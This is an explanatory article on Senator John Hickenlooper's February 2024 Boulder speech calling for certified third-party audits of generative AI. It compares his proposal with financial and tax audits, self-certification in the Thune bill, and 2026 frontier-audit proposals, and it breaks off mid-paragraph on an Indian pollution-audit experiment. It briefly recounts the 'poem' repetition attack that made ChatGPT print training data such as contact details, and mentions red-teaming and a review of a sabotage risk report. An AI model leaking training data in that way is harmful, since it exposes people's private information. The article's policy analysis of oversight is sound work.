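# John Hickenlooper's "Trust, but Verify" speech on AI, February 2024

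## The speech and its setting

On 5 February 2024 John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator from Colorado, gave a speech on artificial intelligence at the University of Colorado Law School in Boulder. He argued that AI companies should not police themselves, and that qualified outsiders should audit generative AI systems, which produce text, images, sound or computer code on request, and check the companies' claims that they comply with federal law. He called his wider plan for regulating AI "Trust, but Verify", after a Russian proverb that President Ronald Reagan made famous in English during his nuclear arms talks with Mikhail Gorbachev in the 1980s.

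Several terms in the proposal have fairly exact meanings. An audit is an examination against stated criteria. A tax audit, for instance, compares a return with the taxpayer's records and the tax code. In a third-party audit, the examiner is a qualified outsider with no stake in the company. (The company is the first party, and a customer or business partner is the second.) A standard is an agreed written rule for making, measuring or checking something. Auditing standards set out what auditors must examine, how, and with what evidence. Certification is a recognised finding that a person, firm or product meets a standard. Hickenlooper proposed certification for auditors, which would show that a firm was fit to examine AI systems but not that any AI system was safe.

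Taking questions after the speech, Hickenlooper said he would call a check before release an "assessment" and a check after release an "audit", but that the two terms were interchangeable.

### The senator and his two hearings

Hickenlooper was mayor of Denver from 2003 to 2011, served as governor of Colorado from 2011 to 2019, and entered the Senate in 2021. He is not a lawyer, and he reminded the Boulder audience that he used to own bars and clubs. Colorado re-elected him in November 2026 (Gioino, 2026, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*).

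Hickenlooper's standing on AI in early 2024 came largely from chairing two Senate subcommittees. One, under the Commerce Committee, dealt with consumer protection, product safety and data security. The other, under the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP), dealt with employment and workplace safety. He had led a hearing on AI in each subcommittee in the autumn of 2023.

The Commerce hearing on 12 September examined how to make AI more transparent to consumers, which uses of it are beneficial or "high-risk", and what policies might make it more trustworthy, according to Senator Hickenlooper's office in *Hickenlooper Chairs Senate Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In his opening statement, Hickenlooper (2023) said companies should build systems that would earn public trust over time and Congress should set "reasonable rules of the road". He did not mention auditors,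 but one of his witnesses, Krishnan (2023), a dean at Carnegie Mellon University, did. Krishnan asked Congress to require standard documentation of the data behind AI models, which a trusted third party could verify "like audited financial statements". For high-stakes uses such as health care, recruiting and criminal justice, Krishnan also wanted an auditor to evaluate the system before anyone deployed it. Hickenlooper's subcommittee therefore had a written proposal for AI audits five months before he spoke in Boulder, though this does not show that he took the idea from Krishnan's testimony.

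The second hearing, on 31 October, was about work. Senators asked how employers and workers were preparing for AI, and how to bring AI training to small businesses and rural communities, according to Senator Hickenlooper's office in *Hickenlooper Chairs Senate Hearing on Utilizing Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The tone was reassuring. Hickenlooper opened by saying he expected the hearing to show there was "nothing to be afraid of in this future", according to the official record, the Senate HELP Committee's *AI and the Future of Work* (2024). The senior Republican, Mike Braun of Indiana, worried more that rules would hold back the technology. By February Hickenlooper was telling his audience that an unregulated industry developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, "should scare us all into action".

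### The conference in Boulder

Phil Weiser, Colorado's attorney general at the time of the speech, founded Silicon Flatirons, a technology-policy centre at the law school. Its annual conference, held on 4 and 5 February 2024, was about the effect of geopolitical division on technology law. As Silicon Flatirons explained in *Global Fractures in Technology Policy* (2024), countries and American states were writing different rules for AI, data privacy and competition while international cooperation was getting harder. Hickenlooper closed the conference with a keynote, followed by a conversation with Brad Bernthal, the centre's executive director.

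Other speakers had already discussed many of the topics in Hickenlooper's speech. In Silicon Flatirons' transcript, *2024 Flagship Conference* (2024), Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the panel on AI regulation that nobody can know for certain what risks remain inside a large general-purpose model. He cited an experiment in which researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever and it began to print pieces of its training data, including somebody's phone number and email address. Ohm concluded that self-regulation would never be enough and that more people needed to examine the models, including government auditors and "red teams", testers who deliberately try to make a system misbehave. He also thought it futile to license a model before release, because its risks are hardest to know then. He preferred that regulators and companies keep searching for faults together,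 as they do in consumer-product and road safety. By the same reasoning, an audit before release would be limited in what it could find.

Harry Surden, the Colorado law professor who moderated the panel, was warier of regulating early. He had reviewed what policymakers feared about social media between 2006 and 2008 and found that they had mostly missed the harms people now complain of, such as device addiction and damage to teenagers' mental health. He therefore wanted to regulate in repeated rounds, each addressing harms already visible. Scott Deutchman of Google agreed that AI needed regulation and asked for rules in proportion to risk.

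The session just before Hickenlooper's was on lies, misinformation and deepfakes, which are synthetic images, video or audio that imitate real people. Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Virginia, opened it by citing a 2019 estimate of 14,000 deepfakes online. She said about 90 per cent were sex videos, and nearly all of those showed women's faces. The number had since grown enormously, she said, and a single photograph was now enough to make a deepfake. Fake pornographic images of the singer Taylor Swift had just spread across social media, and Hickenlooper had written to the heads of X and Meta about them.

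The session closest to Hickenlooper's theme took place the evening before his speech. Alan Davidson ran the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. He told Weiser about a project on "AI accountability" that the agency had begun before ChatGPT appeared. The agency was studying how to establish that an AI system works as its developer claims, and what should follow if it does not. Davidson's model was financial auditing, which has auditing firms and standards for them to apply. AI had no comparable system, and he thought building one would take years. Weiser asked what would happen if a company displayed a seal of approval and the assessment behind it turned out to be fraudulent. Davidson answered that the agency's report would address consequences.

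NTIA published the report on 27 March 2024, seven weeks after the conference. The project's April 2023 request for comment had drawn more than 1,400 responses, according to Nextgov's *NTIA's latest policy recommendations look to improve AI accountability* (2024). In a fact sheet, NTIA (2024) listed eight sets of recommendations. It said the federal government should work with interested groups on guidelines for AI audits and auditors, and it called for independent audits and regulatory inspections of high-risk models and systems. It also suggested federal registries of high-risk AI deployments, of incidents and of audits. Davidson told reporters that the government "ought to require independent audits of the highest risk AI systems" and gave as examples systems that directly affect physical safety or health, Roll Call reported in *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability*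 (2024).

In early 2024, Hickenlooper and the Biden administration both called for outside auditors, but they differed on which AI systems to audit. Hickenlooper spoke of generative AI systems in general, which would include harmless ones such as a greeting-card generator. NTIA sorted systems by the harm they could do and proposed mandatory audits only for the most dangerous. Neither could impose audits alone, because NTIA is an advisory agency and Hickenlooper needed Congress to act.

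### Law and policy in February 2024

The United States had no general federal law on AI. "We don't have legislation yet," Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, told the regulation panel. Hickenlooper pointed out in the speech that companies using AI still had to obey older laws on consumer protection, civil rights and the privacy of health and financial data. Under his proposal, an auditor verifying "compliance with federal laws and regulations" that month would have had to work from those older laws.

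Existing federal measures were mostly voluntary. In July 2023 the White House had obtained commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. No statute required the companies to keep them. One of the main promises was to develop a system for marking AI-generated content and certifying its source, according to Senator Hickenlooper's office in *Hickenlooper, Thune Urge Federal Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Deutchman also mentioned transparency and red-teaming.

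In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to identifying, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems. NIST is a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and does not regulate AI companies. In April 2023 Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn, the senior Republican on his Commerce subcommittee, wrote to technology companies to ask how they were using the framework. Hickenlooper reported in September that the responses showed it was helping companies build accountability, transparency and fairness into their products. He based this on the companies' own accounts, a kind of evidence he would call insufficient in his Boulder speech.

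President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 went further. Most of it instructed federal agencies, and Kerry judged that it put the United States ahead of every other country in controlling its government's use of AI. It also invoked the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. Days later the administration announced an AI Safety Institute within NIST to develop tests and guidelines for advanced models. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, and that June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

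Congress had several AI bills before it. Hickenlooper had recently introduced one of them, the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, with senators of both parties. It would set transparency requirements for companies that develop or deploy AI. Congress was still weighing rules for AI in September 2026, when McDaniel (2026) published *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*. Hickenlooper complained in a letter that November that the Senate was "acting too slowly" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

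Europe was well ahead of the United States in regulating AI. On 2 February 2024, three days before the speech, representatives of the European Union's 27 governments unanimously endorsed the final text of the AI Act, which entered into force that August. The Act bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others according to their risk. For high-risk uses it requires a "conformity assessment", a check that the system meets the law's requirements, and Kerry explained that these checks would rely on international technical standards. Hickenlooper mentioned the vote near the end of his speech and remarked that even sceptics such as France, Germany and Italy had signed on. He did not suggest copying the Act, and he told Bernthal afterwards that Congress would not try to align with the Europeans immediately: "They're going faster. And they're not asking our opinion."

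### Two texts of the speech

There are two written versions of the speech. Senator Hickenlooper's office published one the same day in a press release, *Hickenlooper Proposes AI Auditing Standards, Calls for Protecting Consumer Data, Increasing Transparency* (2024), which has a summary followed by a version labeled as the full text. The other is the Silicon Flatirons conference transcript, which also covers the conversation and questions afterwards. The speech took about fourteen minutes and the discussion nearly half an hour.

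Hickenlooper told the audience he would read the speech as an experiment, because he finished a third sooner when he read. He therefore had a script, but his office's version seems to follow what he said aloud. It includes an aside about Congress being productive "on occasion" and a stray reference to "copywriters" in a question about copyright. It also has "privacy" in square brackets where he calls for federal "policy" legislation in the transcript. The transcript misspells NIST as "NEST" and splits his warning about artificial general intelligence into two sentences, so that the development of the technology seems to be what should scare people. With the office's punctuation, the danger is an unregulated industry developing it.

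The two versions agree almost word for word on auditing, so either can be cited for his proposal. The summary at the top of the release is less reliable because it extends the call for auditing practices to "classical" AI systems, the older kinds that sort, predict or recommend. The speech mentions only generative AI when it calls for audits.

The summary also gives the plan a different name, quoting Hickenlooper as calling it "Trust but verify, holding AI to its promise". Those words appear in neither version of the speech. In both, he says that "for now" the name is "Trust, but Verify: A Path to AI's Promise", so that title is better supported. He then said, "trust but verify is a cliche. But this is real stuff", a remark that appears only in the transcript.

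## Why Hickenlooper opposed self-policing, and the three areas he wanted regulated

Hickenlooper's case against self-policing was mainly an argument from social media. It had four steps:

1. Congress largely let social media companies regulate themselves, and people suffered serious harm.
2. AI companies are in a similar position, and people are already using their products to do harm.
3. The decisions these companies make now will affect everyone, possibly for generations.
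4. Congress should therefore make the rules, and not "the for-profit AI companies themselves".

In the text his office released, Senator Hickenlooper blamed "endless YouTube recommendations" for radicalising terrorists who went on to kill. He spoke of young people who took their own lives after seeing troubling content "again and again", and of children sexually exploited on the platforms. Bills to address these harms had "languished" in Congress. He also gave more recent examples involving AI. Scammers were cloning voices to deceive children and the elderly, a robocall in New Hampshire had used a fake Biden voice to discourage people from voting, and the Taylor Swift deepfakes had stayed online for many hours.

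He ended with his warning about an unregulated industry developing artificial general intelligence, which he said generative AI "may one day become". He gave no reasons for the prediction and did not describe what such a system might do. Lawmakers acted late on social media, but they were still able to act. Hickenlooper seems to have feared that if they were late again with artificial general intelligence, they would no longer have that chance.

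### How well the comparison holds

Hickenlooper offered no evidence that missing rules caused the harms of social media. Sexual exploitation of children was already a federal crime, so that example points to weak enforcement at least as much as to a missing law. For radicalisation and suicide, he would have had to show that the recommendations contributed and that Congress could have passed a rule that changed them. In the discussion afterwards, he said companies kept sending harmful images to vulnerable girls even after they knew that more of these girls were killing themselves. If he was right, voluntary restraint failed, but early legislation might have failed too. Harry Surden had found that policymakers of 2006 to 2008 mostly worried about the wrong things.

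Section 230, part of a 1996 law, also protects social media companies from most lawsuits over what their users post. Hickenlooper told Brad Bernthal that Congress created it when nobody was sure the new technology could pay for itself, according to the Silicon Flatirons transcript. He expected Congress to address it for AI "to make sure that we don't make that same mistake". But a chatbot's answer comes from the company's own model rather than another user, and in early 2024 the courts had not settled whether Section 230 covered it. AI companies may therefore have been easier to sue than social media companies, even without a new law.

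Companies using AI still had to obey the older laws that Hickenlooper listed. Two of his examples show how far older law could reach. Three days after the speech, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law on robocalls covered voices made with AI. But no federal criminal statute specifically covered sexual deepfakes of adults until the Take It Down Act of May 2025. Employment may have been another gap. Construction Reporter reported that Brad Newman, co-chair of the American Bar Association's AI subcommittee, considered existing laws inadequate there and wanted the federal government to act.

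The comparison therefore supports filling particular gaps more than it supports the picture of a "wild, unregulated" industry. It is also consistent with his call for auditors, since a company can break an existing law without anyone outside it noticing.

### Innovation and incumbents

Opponents of early regulation worry that it will slow innovation and protect companies that are already large. Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, then the senior Republican on the Senate HELP Committee, wrote in a committee white paper that broad, top-down frameworks "risk entrenching incumbent companies as the perpetual leaders in AI". Bernthal raised the same problem in Boulder, where an earlier panel had discussed some 1,800 pages of rules from Ofcom, the British communications regulator. He pointed out that start-ups, unlike big companies, don't have the lawyers to read them.

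Rules can also cost money and achieve little. Christopher Yoo, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told the conference that when AOL and Time Warner merged, the government required the company to open its instant messaging to competitors. He thought the requirement helped nobody and only added costs, and the government eventually lifted it.

Colorado soon had its own version of this dispute. Governor Jared Polis signed a state AI law in May 2024, three months after the speech, but changed his mind when technology companies complained that it would stifle innovation, The Colorado Sun (2025) reported. The Colorado Sun's opinion article *Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026) cited a Colorado Chamber Foundation report that the law had helped drive technology companies away, and an estimate that it put $5.5 billion of the state's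 output and 30,000 jobs at risk. The episode is better evidence of strong company resistance to such laws than of economic harm from them, because the foundation belongs to a business lobby and the estimate covers possible losses, not measured ones.

Hickenlooper argued in the speech that protecting people is "good business", because consumers will trust products built with safety and privacy in mind. This argument is incomplete, because if buyers could easily recognise a safe product, companies would already have a reason to make one and would hardly need a law. The argument is strongest where buyers cannot tell whether a product is safe, which is also where an outside check would be most useful. He also argued that a single set of international rules would let American companies "large and small" compete on equal terms. One set of rules is cheaper to follow than several, but it could still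 be too long for a small company.

In the discussion, he went further and largely accepted the objection. He said incumbents in almost every field create "oceans of regulations" that really protect them. He wanted only "the simplest, most basic protections" against clearly high risks, and mentioned facial recognition and health information. When Bernthal remarked that the balance was tricky, Hickenlooper answered, "That's exactly what the lobbyists say."

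### Self-certification in his own bill

Governments can let companies judge themselves in several ways. Under self-regulation, a company writes its own rules and decides whether it has kept them. Under self-reporting, it tells the government or the public what it has done, whoever wrote the rules. Under self-certification, it formally declares it meets a standard, often one set by the government, and may face penalties if the declaration is false.

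Hickenlooper rejected self-regulation outright. He was milder about self-reporting, saying only that "in the long-term" the country could not rely on it "alone". He did not mention self-certification, although he had co-sponsored a bill that depended on it less than three months earlier.

John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, introduced the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act on 15 November 2023 with Hickenlooper and four other senators. The full text is in the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2023). Its requirements depended on how a company used AI:

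- **Generative AI on internet platforms.** Platforms had to tell users that they used it. Small platforms were exempt.
- **"High-impact" systems**, which help decide who gets housing, jobs, credit, education, health care or insurance. Companies using them had to send the Commerce Department a report on design and safety before deployment and every year after that.
- **"Critical-impact" systems**, used in certain kinds of biometric identification, critical infrastructure or criminal justice where they pose a significant risk to safety or constitutional rights. Companies had to assess the risks themselves at least 30 days before release, and later certify that the systems met Commerce Department standards.

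The bill's section on certification was titled "Self-certification of compliance". A company could not certify a system if reasonable care would have shown the certificate to be materially false. The department could fine violators up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and could stop an intentional violator from deploying critical-impact systems. But the bill did not require outside testing before a company certified a system, and the department could not block a release because of a risk assessment. The department might not even see the assessment before release, since the company had 90 days after finishing it to submit its report.

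The bill would therefore have replaced self-regulation with government standards for critical-impact systems, while still relying heavily on self-reporting and self-certification. Most chatbots would not have needed a certificate. Hickenlooper's call for outside audits of generative AI went well beyond the bill, and he did not explain in the speech how the audits would fit with it. They could have been added to the bill's system later, which would be consistent with his phrase "in the long-term".

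Thune's office told Axios (2023) that self-certification would cause fewer bottlenecks than federal licensing and allow more innovation. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, called the bill the most comprehensive framework for high-risk AI yet introduced in Congress, but found several shortcomings (*FLI Recommendations for the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*).

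A Senate committee later amended the bill. In July 2024 the Office of Senator John Thune (2024) still described a system in which companies "would self-certify compliance". The amended text, which the U.S. Congress published that December, dropped "Self-" from the heading but kept the duty almost word for word, so companies would still have written their own certificates. It also gave the Commerce Department explicit power to investigate, including after a third-party report, which would have made the certificates easier to challenge. The bill never became law, and ETO AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists it as defunct.

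### Transparency, privacy and international coalitions

Hickenlooper named three areas that regulation should deal with first. He gave the most detail on "transparency and literacy", where he wanted clear labels on AI-generated images, notice to people when an AI system makes hiring decisions about them, and information about the data behind AI models. His bill was weaker on image labels and hiring notices. It required a general notice on each platform instead of a label on each image, and it made employers report to the Commerce Department but did not require them to tell applicants.

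Blake Reid, a Colorado law professor, told Hickenlooper that people can quickly strip out the hidden data that labels an image's source, and that AI is good at helping them. Hickenlooper did not accept that the problem was insoluble, because AI was also being used to counter it. If the labels did fail, he said, "it devolves to user beware".

On literacy, he mostly asked how blue-collar workers without the time or money to teach themselves would keep up, and how small businesses would learn to use AI. He proposed no programme or budget for either in the speech. The bill proposed a working group that would recommend voluntary education efforts and disband after two years.

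For data privacy, Hickenlooper wanted a comprehensive national law. It would limit the unnecessary personal data that companies collect and sell, and require people's "real consent" to the use of their data, not just a click on a pop-up window. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would enforce it as "cops on the beat". Several states already had privacy laws, and Hickenlooper said in the discussion that only California's allowed individuals to sue. He did not want a federal law to "overwhelm" the states' work, but he did not answer the hard questions of whether it should override their laws or let people everywhere sue.

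By "international coalitions", Hickenlooper meant American leadership in writing norms and technical standards for AI. He argued that scammers will use whichever product has the weakest safeguards, wherever it was built. He asked Congress to give NIST the resources to do research and align its standards with other countries', but he named no sum. He took up part of this in April 2024 with the Future of AI Innovation Act. According to his office's *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Senators Introduce AI Bill to Accelerate Innovation, Strengthen U.S. Leadership* (2024), the bill would have authorised the AI Safety Institute to develop standards and called for a coalition with American allies.

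Hickenlooper's three areas leave open who should be liable when AI does harm. In the speech he asked what rights injured people should have, and whether the law should shield companies that do too little to prevent harm. An audience member then asked who would be responsible if someone used AI to make terrorist propaganda: the user, the model or the company. "All of the above," he said, but added that a useful tool would probably not create liability when someone used it maliciously. He admitted he had not thought through the circumstances. On copyright, he wanted Americans to know where training data comes from, but did not say whether AI companies should need permission from writers and musicians, or have to pay them.

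### Displaced workers and the 35 per cent figure

In Boulder, Hickenlooper warned that AI could displace "huge numbers of workers". He was more worried about jobs than he had been the previous October, when, according to his office, he said AI would in many cases "work hand in hand with the workforce". He proposed no policy for displaced workers in the speech, but in the discussion he recommended apprenticeships. He described three men from a Marseille trucking company who were learning to code so that they could manage the robots that would take over their work. Their employer, the French government and the men themselves shared the cost.

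He also asked who would benefit if AI made workers more productive. He said a Stanford study, which he did not name, showed that generative AI could raise productivity by "more than 35%" within five to ten years. He probably meant *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023). Erik Brynjolfsson is at Stanford, and the 35 per cent figure appears in the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Measuring the Productivity Impact of Generative AI*. In that summary, the figure applies only to the least skilled and least experienced workers, and the average gain was nearly 14 per cent.

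Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied customer-support staff at a large software company that introduced an AI assistant to different workers at different times. The assistant suggested replies during online chats, and workers could use, edit or ignore them. In the November 2024 version of the study, shortly before it appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, they found that the assistant increased problems solved per hour by 15 per cent on average. The gain was 30 per cent for less skilled and less experienced workers, and 36 per cent for the least skilled fifth. The most skilled had no significant gain, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

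Hickenlooper applied a result for beginners in one kind of job to workers in general, and he presented a gain the researchers had already measured as a forecast. The study gives some support to his hope that ordinary workers could benefit, since the weakest performers improved most. But the researchers had no data on wages or total demand for labour, so they could not tell whether the workers received any of the extra value or whether the company would eventually need fewer of them.

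## The proposal for independent auditors and the comparison with financial auditing

Hickenlooper spent less than a minute of his speech on how outside auditors would check that AI companies comply with federal law. He wanted to start by "establishing criteria and a path to certification for third-party auditors". He also wanted a "clear baseline for AI auditing standards", so that companies could not simply hire the cheapest auditor to tick off requirements.

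Compliance with the law is narrower than safety. A model could give dangerous advice without breaking any federal law, and an auditor following Hickenlooper's description would have nothing to report.

Hickenlooper did not say who would write the criteria or certify the auditors, who would pay them, what they could inspect, whether companies could refuse an audit, or what would happen to a company that failed one. In the discussion afterwards, according to the Silicon Flatirons transcript, he said that developers should have to tell users what a product is and what its risks are, and that a company would need that transparency to pass an audit. He added that "there has to be an audit with consequences". This suggests that he wanted audits to be compulsory, but he named no penalty and no agency to impose one. Access matters as much as consequences, because an auditor who sees only what the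 company chooses to show is largely relying on self-reporting, which Hickenlooper said was not enough.

### How a public company's audit works

The comparison with financial auditing comes mainly from the press release, in which Senator Hickenlooper's office likened AI audits to "the financial audits companies undertake". In the speech, he mentioned financial audits only in a list with IT and performance audits, to show that auditing is nothing new.

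Federal securities law requires publicly traded American companies to publish yearly accounts and have an outside accounting firm audit them. The auditor compares the accounts with generally accepted accounting principles, which are detailed rules on matters such as when a company may count a sale as revenue. To check the sales figure, an auditor might pick a sample of sales, trace each one to a contract and a delivery record, and ask customers what they owe. The auditor then gives an opinion on whether the accounts present the company's finances fairly. The opinion provides reasonable assurance but does not guarantee that nobody committed fraud.

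Much of the present system of financial auditing dates from the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had hidden large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while also earning large consulting fees from the company. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to set auditing standards, inspect audit firms and punish bad work. The Act also barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and made a committee of independent directors, rather than executives, responsible for hiring the auditors.

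Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, drew on this history for a proposal to audit the companies that build the most capable AI models. AI has few of the same supports:

| | Public-company audit | AI audit, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Federal law requires one every year | No general federal duty; New York City requires audits of some hiring tools, and Illinois will require them of large frontier developers from 2028 |
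| Rules to audit against | Accounting principles | Older general laws, some state AI laws, companies' own policies |
| Auditing standards | Binding PCAOB standards | Early and mostly voluntary standards |
| Auditors | State-licensed accountants, under federal independence rules | No common licence or independence rule |
| Access | Auditors can withhold an opinion if they cannot see the records, and misleading them is illegal | Usually a matter of contract; in December 2025 most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, according to Brundage and colleagues |
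| Overseer | PCAOB, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission | No federal equivalent |

Hickenlooper asked for auditing standards and certified auditors for AI. Enron was legally required to hire an auditor, and its auditors at Arthur Andersen were already licensed and worked under professional standards. Congress later concluded that financial auditing also needed an overseer and stricter rules on conflicts of interest, but Hickenlooper proposed neither for AI.

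A company's accounts for 2025 describe a year that is over, but a developer can alter an AI model the week after an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and want each audit to lapse when those conditions change.

Hickenlooper's other example was tax, where the government does the auditing: "We don't just take your word that you're paying your taxes". The Internal Revenue Service picks the returns and can demand records and impose penalties, and the taxpayer neither chooses nor pays the examiner. The tax system therefore has rules on several points that his proposal left open, but the example supports government inspection more than private auditing.

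Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire enough experts to inspect AI systems or keep up with the technology, though they credit American and British government testers with finding faults that developers fixed before release. They prefer private auditors under public supervision. The Cato Institute (2026) objected that the White House's framework for testing advanced models would keep its criteria and evaluators secret, so outsiders would have to trust the government as well as the companies.

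### Checking one claim about a hiring model

Suppose a company sells a generative model that reads job applications and recommends applicants to interview. The company says it tested the model for bias before release, and an auditor has to confirm this.

The auditor needs a definition of bias. One common measure is the impact ratio. It is the percentage of a group that the model recommends, divided by the percentage for the group with the highest rate. If the model recommends 300 of 1,000 men (30 per cent) and 168 of 800 women (21 per cent), the ratio for women is 21 ÷ 30, or 0.7. Federal guidelines of 1978 treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, so the auditor would need to examine this model more closely.

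Whether an audit finds bias can depend on the measure it uses. For tools that give each applicant a score, New York City's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argued in *Local Law 144* that this comparison cannot reliably detect bias, because it ignores most of the distribution of scores. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the shares are equal and their ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, all ten could be men.

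The company's claim is also about timing, so the auditor needs dated records of the test and proof that the company sold the same version it tested. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argued that oversight begins too late without records made at the time. To judge the quality of the test, the auditor would have to see the test data and repeat the test, preferably on real applicants, which can be laborious. *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for building such evidence into AI systems, points out that with a closed system the auditor has to reconstruct each applicant's score from logs. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also had trouble with data reliability and with deciding which demographic groups to include.

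An auditor with only public access could submit pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's name. This might reveal bias, but it could not show what the company tested before release. A full audit requires access to internal records and some knowledge of statistics, machine learning and employment law, so it may need a team instead of one auditor.

The auditor should also have no stake in the audit's result, which means more than not owning shares in the company. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, sets minimum conditions for independence in its AEF-1 standard. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objected that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also argued that evaluators may go easy on a company because they want to be invited back. Disclosure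 rules can deal with past jobs fairly easily, but an auditor's hope of future work is much harder to police.

A successful audit would establish less than a customer might think. The company's claim to have tested the model for bias would be true even if it had found a ratio of 0.7 and released the model anyway. A claim that the model complied with federal discrimination law would be stronger, but no single number can show whether it is true, because an employer can defend a selection method that disadvantages one group by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. Judges decide whether that defence succeeds.

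### What auditors could check without AI rules

In the same passage, Hickenlooper conceded that the "exact rules are still being discussed", which raises the question of what standards his auditors would have used.

Auditors could check AI systems against some existing laws. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, because its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000. *Pramana* cites the case as establishing that existing discrimination law applies to AI hiring tools. A settlement sets no binding precedent, but the case shows that the agency could act without a new statute. An audit could easily have caught a fixed age limit. Most legal duties are vaguer, and an auditor would need agreed tests before reporting that a company had met them.

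Auditors can also hold a company to its own promises. Brundage and colleagues would have them check a developer's safety claims and compare its conduct with its published policies, applicable regulations and good industry practice. But a company can make its audit easier by promising less. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now reduce this problem by setting some outside criteria for the largest developers. According to Brundage and colleagues, the two laws fully cover information security, partly cover deliberate misuse and unintended behaviour, and do not cover social harms such as addiction to AI. However, these are state laws, and Hickenlooper wanted auditors to check compliance with federal ones.

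### Whether the methods are good enough

In the week of the speech, Nicola Morini Bianzino, global chief technology officer of the accounting firm EY, doubted that anyone could certify an AI system. He told Axios, in *Everybody wants to audit AI, but nobody knows how*, that AI audits might look more like a bank's risk management than "a certifying mark". "Honestly, I don't know technically how we would do that," he said. EY hoped to sell AI audits, so he had little reason to exaggerate the difficulty. Laura Newinski, chief operating officer of the rival firm KPMG, said it was developing AI audit services, including statements on whether data sets are accurate and meet certain standards. Checking data is more feasible than certifying a whole system, but a model trained on good data can still behave badly.

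Nearly two years later, Brundage and colleagues found that full audits of frontier AI companies still did not exist. They proposed four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice, and they count the research group METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the earliest examples. At the second level, auditors would see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole company, not just one system. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only at the fourth could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. Bianzino's doubt therefore still holds for a strong guarantee of safety, but some useful audits, such as checking whether a hiring model recommends women less often than men, do not require the fourth level.

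In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) designed a simpler assurance procedure with an interview protocol, a scoring matrix and a report template. They tried it on two systems, one of them an allocation tool in a public agency, and found early evidence that it worked in different organisations and identified problems specific to each system. Two trials are too few to support a national standard. In July 2026 NIST began a programme of independent model evaluations on "blind" data, which developers do not see beforehand. ExecutiveGov reported that this design should make models easier to compare and keeps the test data out of their training. The programme measures performance but does not certify that a company obeys the law.

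By September 2026, key AI companies had committed to letting outside evaluators examine their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). As the title suggests, this access may still not produce useful results. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questioned whether Anthropic's version would produce meaningful oversight. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents leading developers, cautiously supports outside assessments "where appropriate", as a complement to the work of internal teams.

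The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties organisation in Washington, has been sympathetic to outside assessment but concerned that it could be done badly. Bogen (2025), who works at the centre, warned in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* that vague terms allow "checkbox compliance", which looks rigorous but misses the real risks. She wrote that sound assessment needs clear goals, a suitable mix of methods, specific metrics and money for independent oversight. In the centre's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), Bogen and two colleagues added that a poorly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. Hickenlooper had given his auditors a goal, legal compliance, but had not specified methods, metrics or funding.

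### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company for work has a reason to please it. The problem could be severe in AI because only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so an audit firm that lost one of them as a client might lose much of its income. Hickenlooper recognised the danger of companies shopping for the cheapest auditor and believed baseline standards could prevent it.

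The best evidence against relying on standards alone comes from pollution control in India. The state of Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to hire certified auditors, who measured emissions against legal limits. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe a two-year experiment they ran with 473 factories. For 233 of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool and remeasured some of the emissions to check their work. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

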